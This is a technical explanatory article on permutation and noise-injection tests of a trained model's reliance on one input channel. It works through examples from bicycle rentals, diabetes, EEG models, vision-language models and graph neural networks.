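# Permutation and noise-injection tests of which input channel a trained model relies on

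## What does it mean to test a model's reliance on one input channel?

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to examples by a computer, that takes inputs and returns a prediction. Many models take several kinds of input. A model that answers questions about pictures receives an image and a sentence, and a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic may receive the properties of its atoms and the bonds between them. An input channel is one of these kinds of input, treated as a unit. Permutation and noise-injection tests measure how much a trained model relies on a single channel. The analyst corrupts that channel, usually by shuffling its values among the examples, leaves the others unchanged, and records how much worse the predictions become.

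The analyst needs only the finished model and some examples with known answers. The test doesn't use the model's internal weights, so it works on both a short linear formula and a large neural network. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, mention three uses for measures of reliance: finding the inputs that need precise measurement, making an opaque model more transparent, and identifying the circumstances in which it would fail.

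### An example with bicycle rentals

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals. Their data set covers 731 days and gives 12 features for each day, including temperature, humidity, wind speed, season and day of the week. On days outside its training data, the model's typical error was 623 rentals, and it accounted for 90% of the day-to-day variance. The features fall fairly naturally into two channels, weather and calendar.

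A loss function turns each prediction error into a number. With squared error, a common choice, a miss by 20 rentals counts four times as much as a miss by 10. The model's loss on a data set is the average over all the examples.

Suppose the analyst now shuffles the weather readings among the 731 days. The data contain as many hot days and as many windy days as before, so the marginal distribution of the weather (how often each value occurs) stays the same, but the joint distribution (how often each combination of weather, calendar and rentals occurs) changes. A busy Saturday in July may now be paired with the weather of a wet Tuesday in January. As Ewald and colleagues point out, the shuffle breaks both the link between the weather and the label, meaning the outcome that the model predicts, and the link between the weather and the other inputs. The model's predictions stay the same if it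 ignores the weather, but if it uses the weather, they change and its loss normally goes up.

### The procedure step by step

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of a Python library for machine learning, gives the procedure for a single column of a table. For a whole channel it runs as follows.

1. Score the trained model on held-out data, that is, on examples that played no part in its training.
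2. Shuffle the channel's values among those examples. Leave the labels and the other channels in place.
3. Score the same model on the shuffled data, without training it again.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the scoring several times, and average the results.

The permutation score, also called permutation importance, is the gap between the original score and the average score after shuffling, measured as a fall in accuracy or a rise in error. When a channel has several columns, they all need the same shuffle so that, in a weather channel, each day's humidity stays with that day's temperature. Otherwise the shuffling also breaks the relations between the channel's columns, which is a different test.

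The shuffle is repeated because the result of any single shuffle depends partly on chance. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for such tests, recommends several repetitions to stabilise the estimate. Held-out data matter because a model can memorise incidental details of its training examples. If a feature scores high on the training data but low on held-out data, the model may have overfitted to it.

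scikit-learn's own example is a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes in patients. On held-out patients its R², the share of variance for which the model accounts, was 0.356. With 30 shuffles per feature, permuting one blood measurement lowered R² by 0.204 on average, permuting body mass index lowered it by 0.176, blood pressure by 0.088 and sex by 0.056. These four scores add up to 0.524, more than the 0.356 that the model had to lose. Permutation scores are therefore not shares of a total, and the arithmetic of a simpler model below shows why.

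The procedure belongs to a wider family of methods, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes by three choices: how to remove an input, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effect. The basic permutation test removes a channel by shuffling it, measures the loss or accuracy, and summarises the effect of removing each channel individually.

### Original loss, switched loss and reliance

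Fisher and colleagues give the test an exact definition. Write X₁ for the channel under test, X₂ for all the other inputs, Y for the label, f for the model and L for the loss function. Let X₁′ be the same channel's value from another example, drawn independently. Then, with E for the average over the whole population:

original loss = E[ L(Y, f(X₁, X₂)) ]

switched loss = E[ L(Y, f(X₁′, X₂)) ]

The model's reliance on the channel is the switched loss divided by the original loss. One can also define it as the switched loss minus the original loss, which is the ideal form of the previous section's permutation score. X₁ may hold any number of columns, so the definition covers whole channels as well as single features.

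To estimate the switched loss from a sample, Fisher and colleagues pair each example's X₁ with the label and other inputs of every other example. The 731 days of bicycle data give 533,630 pairings. They don't pair an example with itself, since that would restore the original value and bias the estimate. A single random shuffle takes less computation because it only samples from these pairings, but the sampling makes its result vary from one run to the next.

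For example, let the true outcome be y = 2a + b + e, where a and b are independent inputs, each with variance 1, and e is unpredictable noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the model has learned the correct formula, f = 2a + b, and the loss is squared error.

- With both inputs intact, the model's error is e. The average square of e is 1, so the original loss is 1.
- With a permuted, the model receives some other example's value a′, and its error is 2(a − a′) + e. The difference of two independent values has variance 2. The factor 2 in front multiplies that by 4, which gives 8, and the noise adds 1. The switched loss is 9.
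- With b permuted, the error is (b − b′) + e, and the switched loss is 2 + 1 = 3.

As a ratio, the model's reliance is thus 9 on a and 3 on b; as a difference, it is 8 and 2. The coefficient of a is twice that of b, but the difference is four times as large because squaring the error also squares the coefficient. A formula that Fisher and colleagues prove for all linear models gives the same values.

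The example also shows why the diabetes scores added up to too much. The two differences, 8 and 2, sum to 10, but a and b together contribute only 5 to the outcome's variance. Permuting a withholds the true value and supplies a false one, which the model uses as if it were correct. Each of these harms to the prediction contributes 4 to the rise of 8.

The ratio and the difference can rank reliance differently. If the noise in the example had variance 10, permuting a would raise the loss from 10 to 18. The difference would still be 8, but the ratio would fall from 9 to 1.8. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio because it can be compared across problems whose outcomes have different scales. They grant that the difference is the more stable estimate when the original loss is small. Dividing by a loss close to zero can make the ratio enormous.

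A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the channel doubles the loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance measurable by the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, meaning the model does better on scrambled input, when the model has learned a relation backwards. For the same outcome, y = 2a + b + e, the faulty model f = 2a − b has an error of 2b + e and an original loss of 5. Permuting b changes the error to b + b′ + e and lowers the loss to 3, for a ratio of 0.6. The model f = 2a, which ignores b, would have a loss of 2 and a ratio of exactly 1. Fisher and colleagues show that where a model with reliance below 1 exists, there is often a better one with reliance equal to 1.

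Fisher and colleagues give a real example using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for the risk that they will offend again. Its formula is secret, so they trained their own model to reproduce the scores, using records from Broward County, Florida, and tested it on 2,873 held-out defendants. They permuted groups of inputs together, as one would a channel. The ratio was 1.09 for race and sex, and 2.78 for age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Applying these ratios to COMPAS itself, rather than the substitute model, takes further assumptions, because equally accurate models can rely on a channel to different degrees.

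### From noisy networks to random forests

Noise-based versions of the test came first. In the 1990s, researchers who fitted neural networks to scientific data got accurate predictions but no formula they could read. One remedy was to add random noise to one input, hold the others at their recorded values, and see how the error changed. Fisher and colleagues trace this "perturb" measure to several papers from 1997 onwards, including Scardi and Harding's *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production* (1999). Scardi and Harding trained two small networks, one with 3 inputs and one with 12, to estimate how much organic matter the plankton of Chesapeake Bay produce, then analysed the model's sensitivity.

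*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) brought shuffling into general use. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample of the data, and the examples outside that sample, which Breiman called "out-of-bag", serve as the tree's held-out data. Breiman permuted one variable at a time among these examples, ran them down the tree, and reported the percentage rise in the forest's error. In one data set, the task was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Permuting the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A new forest trained on issue 4 alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes.

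Breiman's version shuffled the input to each tree separately. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the input to the finished model, so the test also works on models that don't use trees. The test is now also used routinely in industry. *FORTE* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that monitors which features the company's recommendation models rely on. Pinterest previously ran a separate computing job for each feature, which was too slow for daily use. It still runs live experiments on users before it removes a feature.

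### What a model uses, what the data hold, and what causes the outcome

Breiman's two runs on the congressional votes were different kinds of test. A fixed-model test corrupts the input of a trained model without retraining it. A retrained test trains a new model on corrupted data, or on data without the channel, and compares its performance with the original's. In the linear example, the best new model trained without a would predict from b alone and have a loss of 5, whereas the fixed model had a loss of 9 when a was permuted. Fisher and colleagues object to treating the retrained comparison as a measure of reliance because it involves two models and does not describe how much either relies on the channel.

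The distinction between the information in a data set and a model's use of it matters because a model can rely on an uninformative input or ignore an informative one. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with an outcome y of variance 1, an input x₁ that is unrelated to y, and a second input x₂ that is an exact copy of x₁. The model predicts x₁ − x₂. On the original data the two inputs cancel, so the prediction is always 0 and the loss is 1. Permuting x₁ stops them cancelling and raises the loss to 3. This gives x₁ a permutation score of 2, even though it is useless for predicting y. In another of their cases, x₂ sets the outcome's average and x₁ affects only its spread. The best possible model under squared error predicts the average, so it ignores x₁ and the permutation score of x₁ is 0, even though the outcome depends on x₁.

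Whether an analyst should study the model's reliance on its inputs or the relationships in the data depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) for Shapley values, a related method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They use lending and biology as examples. An applicant refused by a bank needs to know which inputs affected the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease has little interest in how one particular model works.

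A model can rely on a feature that doesn't cause the outcome it predicts. Shuffling temperatures among days changes the model's input but not the weather, so it doesn't test whether temperature affects bicycle hire. One of the most important features in the bicycle data, under both permutation and retraining, is the number of days since data collection began. That number doesn't itself cause anyone to hire a bicycle, but presumably stands in for things that changed over the period, such as the popularity of the scheme.

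A model's reliance on an input reflects that input's causal effect only under strict conditions. Fisher and colleagues consider a treatment that each patient either receives or doesn't, and a model that returns the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Suppose the other inputs capture everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. The model's reliance on the treatment then grows with the size of the treatment's effect, but it also depends on how many patients are treated. If all of them are, shuffling changes nothing and the ratio is 1, however well the treatment works.

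### Four assumptions

Anyone who reads a permutation score as the extent of a model's reliance on a channel makes four assumptions.

- The model's behaviour on corrupted inputs is informative about its behaviour on real ones. Shuffled bicycle data contain hot days in January, for which the model can only extrapolate. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, blame such unrealistic examples for misleading scores when features depend on one another. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* makes the *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026)

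 case in terms of theory: proof that a model is accurate on real data does not carry over to permuted data without a further condition on which combinations of inputs can occur.
- The analyst can separate the channel from the others. Anyone who knows the season can roughly guess the temperature, and a caption may describe the picture beside it. A model that has lost one channel may recover part of its content from another.
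- The units are exchangeable, so that a value from one example could equally well have come with another. Fisher and colleagues assume independent examples throughout. Consecutive days resemble each other, and so do linked nodes in a network. P-values from permutation also need this assumption.
- The chosen metric registers the channel's use. If permuting a channel lowers a classifier's confidence in the right one of two answers from 95% to 60%, its accuracy stays the same and the permutation score is 0. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, sex stands clear of the variation between shuffles when the metric is R² or squared error, and drops off the list when it is percentage error. Breiman changed metrics for a related reason. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial implementation of random forests, Breiman and Cutler decided in 2003 that the misclassification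 rate was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability that the model gives to the true class minus the highest probability that it gives to any other.

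## What should replace the original values: a permutation, noise or a blank?

Besides shuffling a channel's values, an analyst can add random noise to them, set them all to zero, or take them from an example with a different label. Fisher and colleagues require a replacement to make the channel completely uninformative about the outcome and to leave the channel's marginal distribution unchanged. A random permutation of the whole channel meets both conditions, apart from chance variation in small samples. The alternatives in the table below mostly fail at least one condition, and they can give very different scores for the same model and data.

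| Replacement | What it preserves | What it destroys or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole channel permuted as a block | The channel's marginal distribution, including relations between its columns | Links to the label and to other channels |
| Columns permuted separately | Each column's own marginal distribution | Links to the label and to other channels; relations between columns |
| Noise matched in mean and variance | Each column's mean and variance | All links, relations between columns, and the shape of the distribution |
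| Small added noise | Most of every value, and so most of the links | Fine detail; the variance rises slightly |
| Zeros or averages | At most the mean | All variation, and with it all links |
| Value from an example of the opposite class | Realistic values and the relations between columns | The link to the label, which it reverses |

### Blocks and single columns

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) scores a group of features by shuffling their columns together as a block. Permuting each column separately gives a different number. Suppose a channel consists of two thermometers that always agree, and the outcome is the temperature itself, with variance 1. The model averages the two readings, so its loss is 0.

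- Shuffling the two columns as a block raises the loss to 2.
- Shuffling both columns, each in its own order, raises it to 1.5, because two unrelated false readings partly cancel. It also produces days on which one thermometer shows frost and the other a heatwave.
- Shuffling one column and leaving the other intact raises it to only 0.5.

The two single-column scores add up to 1, half the score of the block. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), a study of bicycle traffic, warns against adding such scores because the model still has all the other columns while the analyst permutes one.

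Some analysts shuffle the labels instead. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), this is equivalent to permuting every input at once, so it can't separate one channel from another.

### Noise with the right mean and variance

Another option is to replace the channel's values with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. For a linear model with squared error, this gives the same average loss as permutation, because that loss depends only on means, variances and correlations. In the earlier example, where the model is 2a + b, replacing a with noise of mean 0 and variance 1 gives a loss of 9, as permutation does.

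Other models can be sensitive to the shape of the distribution. For example, a binary feature that is 1 in 2% of cases has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. Normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation is below zero about 44% of the time and above 0.5 only about 3 times in 10,000. Suppose the label always equals the feature, and a decision tree predicts 1 whenever the feature exceeds 0.5. Permutation makes the tree wrong in 3.9% of cases, because a 1 becomes a 0 in nearly 2% of cases and a 0 becomes a 1 in nearly another 2%. The matched noise makes it wrong in only 2.0%, because the tree almost always predicts 0, as it would if the feature were blanked.

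*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) finds that when high-dimensional models are trained on heavily corrupted inputs, Gaussian noise matched only in mean and variance can replace other noise without changing the result. The finding doesn't cover models trained on clean data and given noise only during the test.

### Small added noise and local slope

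The analyst can also keep the original values and add a little noise to them. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scales the noise to each column's standard deviation, so a strength of 0.1 means a tenth of that standard deviation.

What this measures follows from a short calculation. Let x be the channel's values, σ the size of the noise, and ε a set of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For small σ, the output changes roughly in proportion to the gradient ∇f, the list of the model's slopes with respect to each value in the channel:

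f(x + σε) − f(x) ≈ σ ε·∇f(x)

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross terms, since the random numbers are independent. What remains is

E[ (f(x + σε) − f(x))² ] ≈ σ² ‖∇f(x)‖²

The expected squared change is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient, so a test with small noise measures how steep the model is around the data points. A linear model is equally steep everywhere, so the test ranks its inputs sensibly. With σ = 0.1, the model 2a + b has an expected squared change of 0.04 for a and 0.01 for b, the same four-to-one ratio as under permutation.

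Noise injection can miss a model's reliance on an input if the model has a threshold. Suppose a model's only input is x, and it outputs 1 when x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Half the data lie at −5 and half at +5, so the slope is zero at every data point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes a deviation of ten standard deviations to move a value across the threshold, and the test detects no sensitivity. Permutation gives half the examples a value from the wrong side, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

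Small noise can also overstate importance. The function 0.1 × sin(100x) is a tiny, rapid ripple. If x has variance 1, the ripple appears about 50 times as important as a linear term x under small noise, but only 1/200 as important under permutation.

### Curves of performance against noise level

One remedy is to test many noise levels and plot performance against them. In the threshold example, accuracy is about 98% with a noise standard deviation of 2.5, 84% with 5 and 69% with 10, and it approaches 50% as the noise grows. The flat start of the curve shows that the model tolerates small errors in x, and the later fall shows that it relies on x, while a single noise level would have shown only one of these.

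*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) corrupts images and texts from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, by replacing pixels with the background value and masking words. As one channel becomes more corrupted, the share of the model's decision that the paper's method assigns to it falls towards 0%. The result at 100% corruption is uninformative, because the method always gives a fully corrupted channel a share of 0%. Corruption levels are also hard to compare between channels, because half the pixels of a photograph may still show its subject, while half the words of a question may not be enough to understand it.

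### Wrong evidence and missing evidence

Replacing a in the linear example with its average, 0, leaves the model with an error of 2a + e and a loss of 5. The loss rises by 4, half as much as under permutation, which supplies wrong evidence rather than none. A blank is the better test of what happens when a sensor fails, preferably in the form the failed sensor would deliver. Permutation better imitates records being attached to the wrong patient.

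Replacing a channel's value with one from an example of the opposite class always points the model to the wrong class. Suppose a model relies entirely on one channel and is always right, and 90% of examples belong to one class. Permutation often gives an example a value from its own class, so accuracy falls only to 82%. Opposite-class replacement lowers it to 0%. However, opposite-class replacement breaks both of Fisher and colleagues' conditions, because the channel now predicts the label perfectly in reverse and the rare class supplies 90% of its values instead of 10%. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses a version of this method with visual, audio and text inputs that all depict the same subject. It replaces one input with material about a different subject and uses the fall in accuracy to measure the model's reliance on that input. That fall combines the effects of losing correct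 evidence and adding misleading evidence.

The choice of replacement can make a large difference. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on a task with possessive words under three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70% with no image, 63% with an empty image and 27% with an unrelated one. Meta's Llama-4-Scout scored 39%, 42% and 48% in the same conditions, so an unrelated image does not always harm performance more than an empty or missing one.

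### Is a blank really blank?

A blank is neutral only if the model doesn't treat it as evidence. In the bicycle data, zero is a poor blank for temperature because it would mean a cold day. Zero is at least the average of standardised data, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) notes, but a model can also treat an average value as evidence.

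In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) replaced up to half of each time series with zeros, local averages, random noise or other values. On one data set with two classes, predictions for one class hardly changed with any of the replacements, while predictions for many examples of the other class changed a lot. Their explanation is that a network can learn to associate a fill value with a class, so inserting that value into an example of the class may even reinforce the prediction. Averaging over all examples hides this difference, so scores should also be calculated for each class.

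In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared 11 replacements, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels, on the same image classifiers. They used the fall in the model's output scores to measure how much information each replacement removed. They also measured how far the altered images lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. None did well on both measures, as replacements that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Most weren't neutral either, since the model still confidently predicted some class when they filled the entire image.

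Their analysis of linear models shows why the ranking of inputs depends on the replacement. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's weight times its current value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. With weights of 1 and 3 and current values of 10 and 1, zeroing makes the first input appear more important (10 against 3), but noise makes the second appear three times as important as the first. Picard and colleagues propose a blank tailored to the model, an image that makes the inputs to the model's final layer zero. They reject conditional replacement in which a generative model fills the gap based on the surrounding image, because this can restore the information the test is meant to remove.

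A replacement can also do damage unrelated to the content it replaces. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random text passages from a model in two ways. Using blank tokens lowered the probability the model gave each token by about 3% (0.03 nats per token). Replacing every token in the passage with the same average vector divided that probability by about 5.5 (1.70 nats), whichever passage was hidden. For video and audio, the two methods gave similar results.

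### Noise and swaps in language models

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied activation patching, which corrupts a prompt, restores the original activity of one internal component, and measures how much of the right answer returns. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added strong Gaussian noise to the vectors representing the landmark or replaced its name with that of the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring the original activity was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

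Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on sentences where it has to pick the right one of two names. On intact sentences, the components that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the pattern was the same but with the names exchanged. Under noise, attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, though on some arithmetic tasks swaps produced the sharper peaks.

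More recent comparisons on vision-language models, which take images and text, are mixed:

- *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced internal image signals in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with their average, zeros, noise or a real signal from elsewhere. Zeros and noise caused larger immediate damage, especially on science questions.
- *Seeing without Looking* (2026) offered models the answer "unknown". Gemma-12B chose it in 78% of cases when the image was heavily noisy, 9% when it was largely black, and never when there was no image. LLaVA-7B never chose it under any condition.
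- *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupted images with noise, black or white, then restored the model's internal text signals. On questions about relations between objects, the three versions agreed to within half a percentage point (about 95% correct). On recognition, noise gave 82% and both plain colours 92%.

### Brain recordings with substituted noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested six large pretrained EEG models and a small baseline network on ten data sets, with tasks such as recognising movements and sleep stages. They trained every model on clean recordings and corrupted only the test data, so these are fixed-model tests.

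One of their replacements is matched noise. They used white noise to replace the recording from every electrode in the scalp region that should carry the signal for a task. They passed the noise through the same frequency filters as the data, then scaled it so that its typical amplitude matched the median of the intact electrodes. The result has a plausible amplitude and frequency range but contains none of the original signal.

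Širca and colleagues used this substitution only for attribution maps, which estimate how much each electrode contributes to a prediction, and did not measure accuracy with it. Zeros would be a poor control there because one of their attribution methods multiplies by the input value, so a zeroed electrode automatically gets a contribution of zero. In the two best models, the substitution shifted relevance towards neighbouring motor electrodes on the movement tasks. Relevance stayed at the back of the head on a visual-response task and changed less on the task of telling open from closed eyes. The maps include only correct predictions in the most confident quarter, so they don't show what happens when the models are wrong.

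To measure the effect on accuracy, the study added noise to the same regions, set them to zero, or removed their electrodes from the input. Four of the models accept a varying number of electrodes, so the study could run all three tests on them. The table gives their average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over eight data sets.

| Model | Noise added (−3 dB) | Set to zero | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
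| BrainOmni | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| REVE | 6.5 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| LaBraM | 7.3 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| NeuroRVQ | 9.0 | 11.1 | 6.5 |

BrainOmni lost the most of the four models when the region was set to zero and the least under the other two treatments. Širca and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent fragility comes from how the models handle zeros rather than from the loss of information. The noise column doesn't show the effect of full removal, because at −3 dB the noise has twice the power of the signal and a model may still extract some information from the signal. Noise strength also matters in their tests with noise on all electrodes, where the models differ clearly at moderate levels but most converge at extreme levels on a floor set by the task.

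### Replacing tokens with cluster centres

A replacement can also remove only the detail in a channel. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, did this to seven vision-language models, which represent pieces of text and image internally as vectors called tokens. Using 2,000 ordinary photographs, they sorted each model's text tokens and image tokens into 256 clusters each. During the test they replaced every token of one kind with the centre of its nearest cluster:

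x′ = μ + α(x − μ)

Here x is the original token, μ is the cluster centre and α is the share of the detail that remains. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 every token becomes its cluster centre. Values in between partly replace each token, much like the noise levels in a curve.

On six visual tasks, fully replacing the text tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points, while fully replacing the image tokens lowered it by 6.5. Replacing the text tokens lowered accuracy more in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and task, the two were tied in four, and replacing the image tokens lowered it more in one. Two models improved slightly when their image tokens lost their detail.

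These results don't show that the models rely four times as much on text as on images, because the replaced text included the question, the instructions and the answer options. No model could do the task without these, however well it used the picture. Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they intervened at different depths, layer 12 for text and layer 16 for images, with unequal numbers of tokens. Depth matters a great deal. In one model, replacing the image tokens lowered the score by 22 points at the output of the image-processing part but by only 2 points at layer 16. A small drop also doesn't mean that a model ignores the image, since each token still carries the identity of its cluster, which may be enough for the later layers.

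## How are node features permuted when the nodes are linked?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network computes each node's prediction from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, whereas in a table each prediction depends only on its own row. Shuffling the features among the nodes therefore affects a prediction through both the node's own false features and those of its neighbours.

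The usual notation is X for the node features, A for the edges and Y for the labels. In Cora, a standard test data set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers. X records which of 1,433 words each paper contains, A records citations between papers, and Y is the topic, one of seven. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common and simple design, works in layers. Each layer gives node i a new vector

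zᵢ = σ( Θ × average of x over node i and its neighbours )

where Θ is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The next layer averages these new vectors in the same way, so a two-layer network draws on nodes up to two links away. Averaging works best under homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or similar features.

### Which relations each shuffle breaks

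Shuffling the node features X among all nodes breaks their relations to both the graph structure A and the labels Y, while leaving the relation between A and Y intact.

| Corruption | X with Y | X with A | A with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features permuted among all nodes | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Features permuted within each class | Kept | Broken, except for what class membership implies | Kept |
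| Nodes of the graph relabelled | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Edges rewired | Kept | Broken | Broken |

Relabelling moves each node, along with its features and label, to another node's position in the graph, where it takes over that node's links. The graph's shape stays the same. Rewiring also changes the shape, except for properties the method holds fixed, such as each node's number of links.

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes corruptions of features from corruptions of edges. It includes extreme cases, such as a graph with no edges and one in which every node is linked to every other. Its tests involve retraining, with a new model tuned on each corrupted data set.

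In *On Node Features for Graph Neural Networks*, Duong, Hoang and colleagues (2019) shuffled features among all nodes and left the labels in place. On Cora, the score of one network, DGI, fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On NELL, a graph of entities from a knowledge base, a network called SGC hardly changed (0.81 to 0.80) and DGI improved from 0.69 to 0.82. NELL has 210 classes, so scores this high almost certainly come from networks retrained after the shuffle. A retrained network can use a node's shuffled features as an identifier and learn which identifiers lie near which class, because the shuffle preserves the relation between the links (A) and the labels (Y). A network trained only before the shuffle has not learned the new identifiers.

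Duong and colleagues conclude that a third model, GraphSAGE, relies most on features because shuffling them hurts it most. Their figures support this on only two of five data sets. On the other three, which are citation networks, shuffling hurt GraphSAGE the least of the three models.

### Ordinary values with unusual averages

A permutation keeps every raw value but changes the averages that the network computes from them. Suppose half the nodes are labelled +1 and half −1. Each node has nine neighbours, all from its own class, and one feature, which is its label plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

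- Before the permutation, the neighbour average of a +1 node is 1 plus the average of nine independent noise values, which has variance 1/9. Across all nodes, the difference between the two labels adds a variance of 1, for a total of about 1.11. The averages form two narrow clusters, around +1 and −1.
- After the permutation, each neighbour carries the feature of a random node. A random feature has variance 2, of which 1 comes from the label and 1 from the noise. The average of nine such values has variance 2/9, or about 0.22, and the averages form a single cluster around 0.

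The shuffle leaves the list of raw feature values unchanged, so checking the marginal distribution would not reveal a problem. But the share of neighbour averages between −0.5 and +0.5 rises from about 7% to about 71%. A second layer that learned from averages near +1 and −1 then has to extrapolate to a region where it had few training examples.

With k neighbours, the permutation divides the variance of the average by (k + 1)/2. The variance is unchanged for a node with one neighbour and shrinks about fiftyfold for a node with 100. As the number of neighbours grows, the wrong values increasingly cancel, so permuting the features becomes more like setting them all to the average. The same permutation therefore mostly supplies wrong evidence to nodes with few neighbours and mostly removes evidence from nodes with many.

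Some analysts restrict the shuffle to keep part of the structure. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) tests a network that corrects forecasts at weather stations. The paper permutes a feature first over time, then over stations and the alternative forecasts for each station, so each station's identifier still appears equally often every day.

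The order of permuting and smoothing also matters when the features are smoothed over the graph. *From Global to Local Correlation* (2025) permutes the values first, then smooths them with the same filter used on the original values. Shuffling already smoothed values would create sharp jumps between neighbours that smoothing normally removes.

### A permutation score for one node feature

Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, permute one column of X at a time. Their score for feature m is

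δₘ = Acc(Y, f(X, A)) − Acc(Y, f(X̃⁽ᵐ⁾, A))

where f is the trained network, Acc is its accuracy and X̃⁽ᵐ⁾ is X with column m shuffled among all the nodes. They average over 10 shuffles and measure accuracy on held-out validation nodes. The shuffle has to cover the training nodes as well, since their features enter the predictions for their neighbours.

A high δₘ doesn't show whether the network uses a node's own value or those of its neighbours. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the score identifies which features matter but not why. *UST-GNN* (2025), a study of urban health, reports that permutation gave stable rankings that agreed with known influences such as population density and greenery, but that it ignored the layout of the graph and could inflate the scores of correlated features.

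To justify the score, Navarro and colleagues compare the network's final node vectors with an ideal version. In the ideal, every node has the average features of its class, and no edge joins two classes. Their Theorem 2 bounds the distance between the actual and the ideal vectors after all the features have been shuffled together, as a block. For a GCN with L layers, N nodes and M features, the bound is

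distance ≤ τᴸωᴸ [ (L − 1)(1 + √N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖ + √γ · H ]

with probability at least 1 − M·exp(−t²/2), where the analyst chooses t.

- τ and ω are limits on the steepness of σ and the size of the weights.
- ‖Δ‖ measures the edges between different classes, and ‖X‖ the overall size of the features.
- γ = 2V + αtM√N. V is the total variance of the features, and α is the largest squared difference between any two nodes on any one feature.
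- H adds up, over all pairs of nodes, the mismatch between sharing a class and sharing an edge. A pair contributes |s/p − a/(d + 1)|, where s is 1 if the nodes share a class, a is 1 if an edge joins them, p is the size of the class and d is the first node's number of links.

Theorem 1 gives the corresponding bound for the original features, using the actual distance between each pair of nodes' features instead of √γ. The two bounds therefore differ by a sum over pairs of nodes, where each term is the pair's mismatch times the quantity √γ minus that distance.

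Navarro and colleagues conclude that in graphs with strong homophily, the mismatches can be small, which narrows the gap between the bounds and makes features look unimportant. But they also conclude that the gap in these graphs grows with γ, so any feature with enough variance can look important.

The theorem gives only weak support for either conclusion. The difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the difference between the distances themselves, let alone the fall in accuracy. Shuffling the features also changes the ideal. Every class then has nearly the same average, so a network can be close to the new ideal and still unable to tell the classes apart. In the worked example, the typical distance between a neighbour average and its ideal rises only from 0.33 to 0.47, while the accuracy of a model that predicts the sign of the average falls from 99.9% to 50%.

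The bound is also very loose. The squared distance between two nodes' features is at most αM, and the second term of γ is t√N times αM. On Cora, t must be at least 3.8 for the probability to be above zero, which makes the second term about 200 times the largest possible squared distance. Going from no homophily to perfect homophily also lowers H by only about 1% on Cora, because papers have about four links each and topics have nearly 400 papers.

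Homophily can make a feature look unimportant for a more direct reason. Suppose the example now has two features, each equal to the label plus its own independent noise, and the model adds them and uses the sign of the sum as its prediction.

| Model's input | Accuracy, both features intact | Accuracy, one permuted | Permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node's own features | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
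| Averages over nine same-class neighbours | Nearly 100% | 96% | 4 points |

Averaging makes the intact feature reliable enough to predict nearly as well alone, and dilutes the false values of the permuted feature. The model weights the two features equally with and without the graph, but the score is about five times smaller with it.

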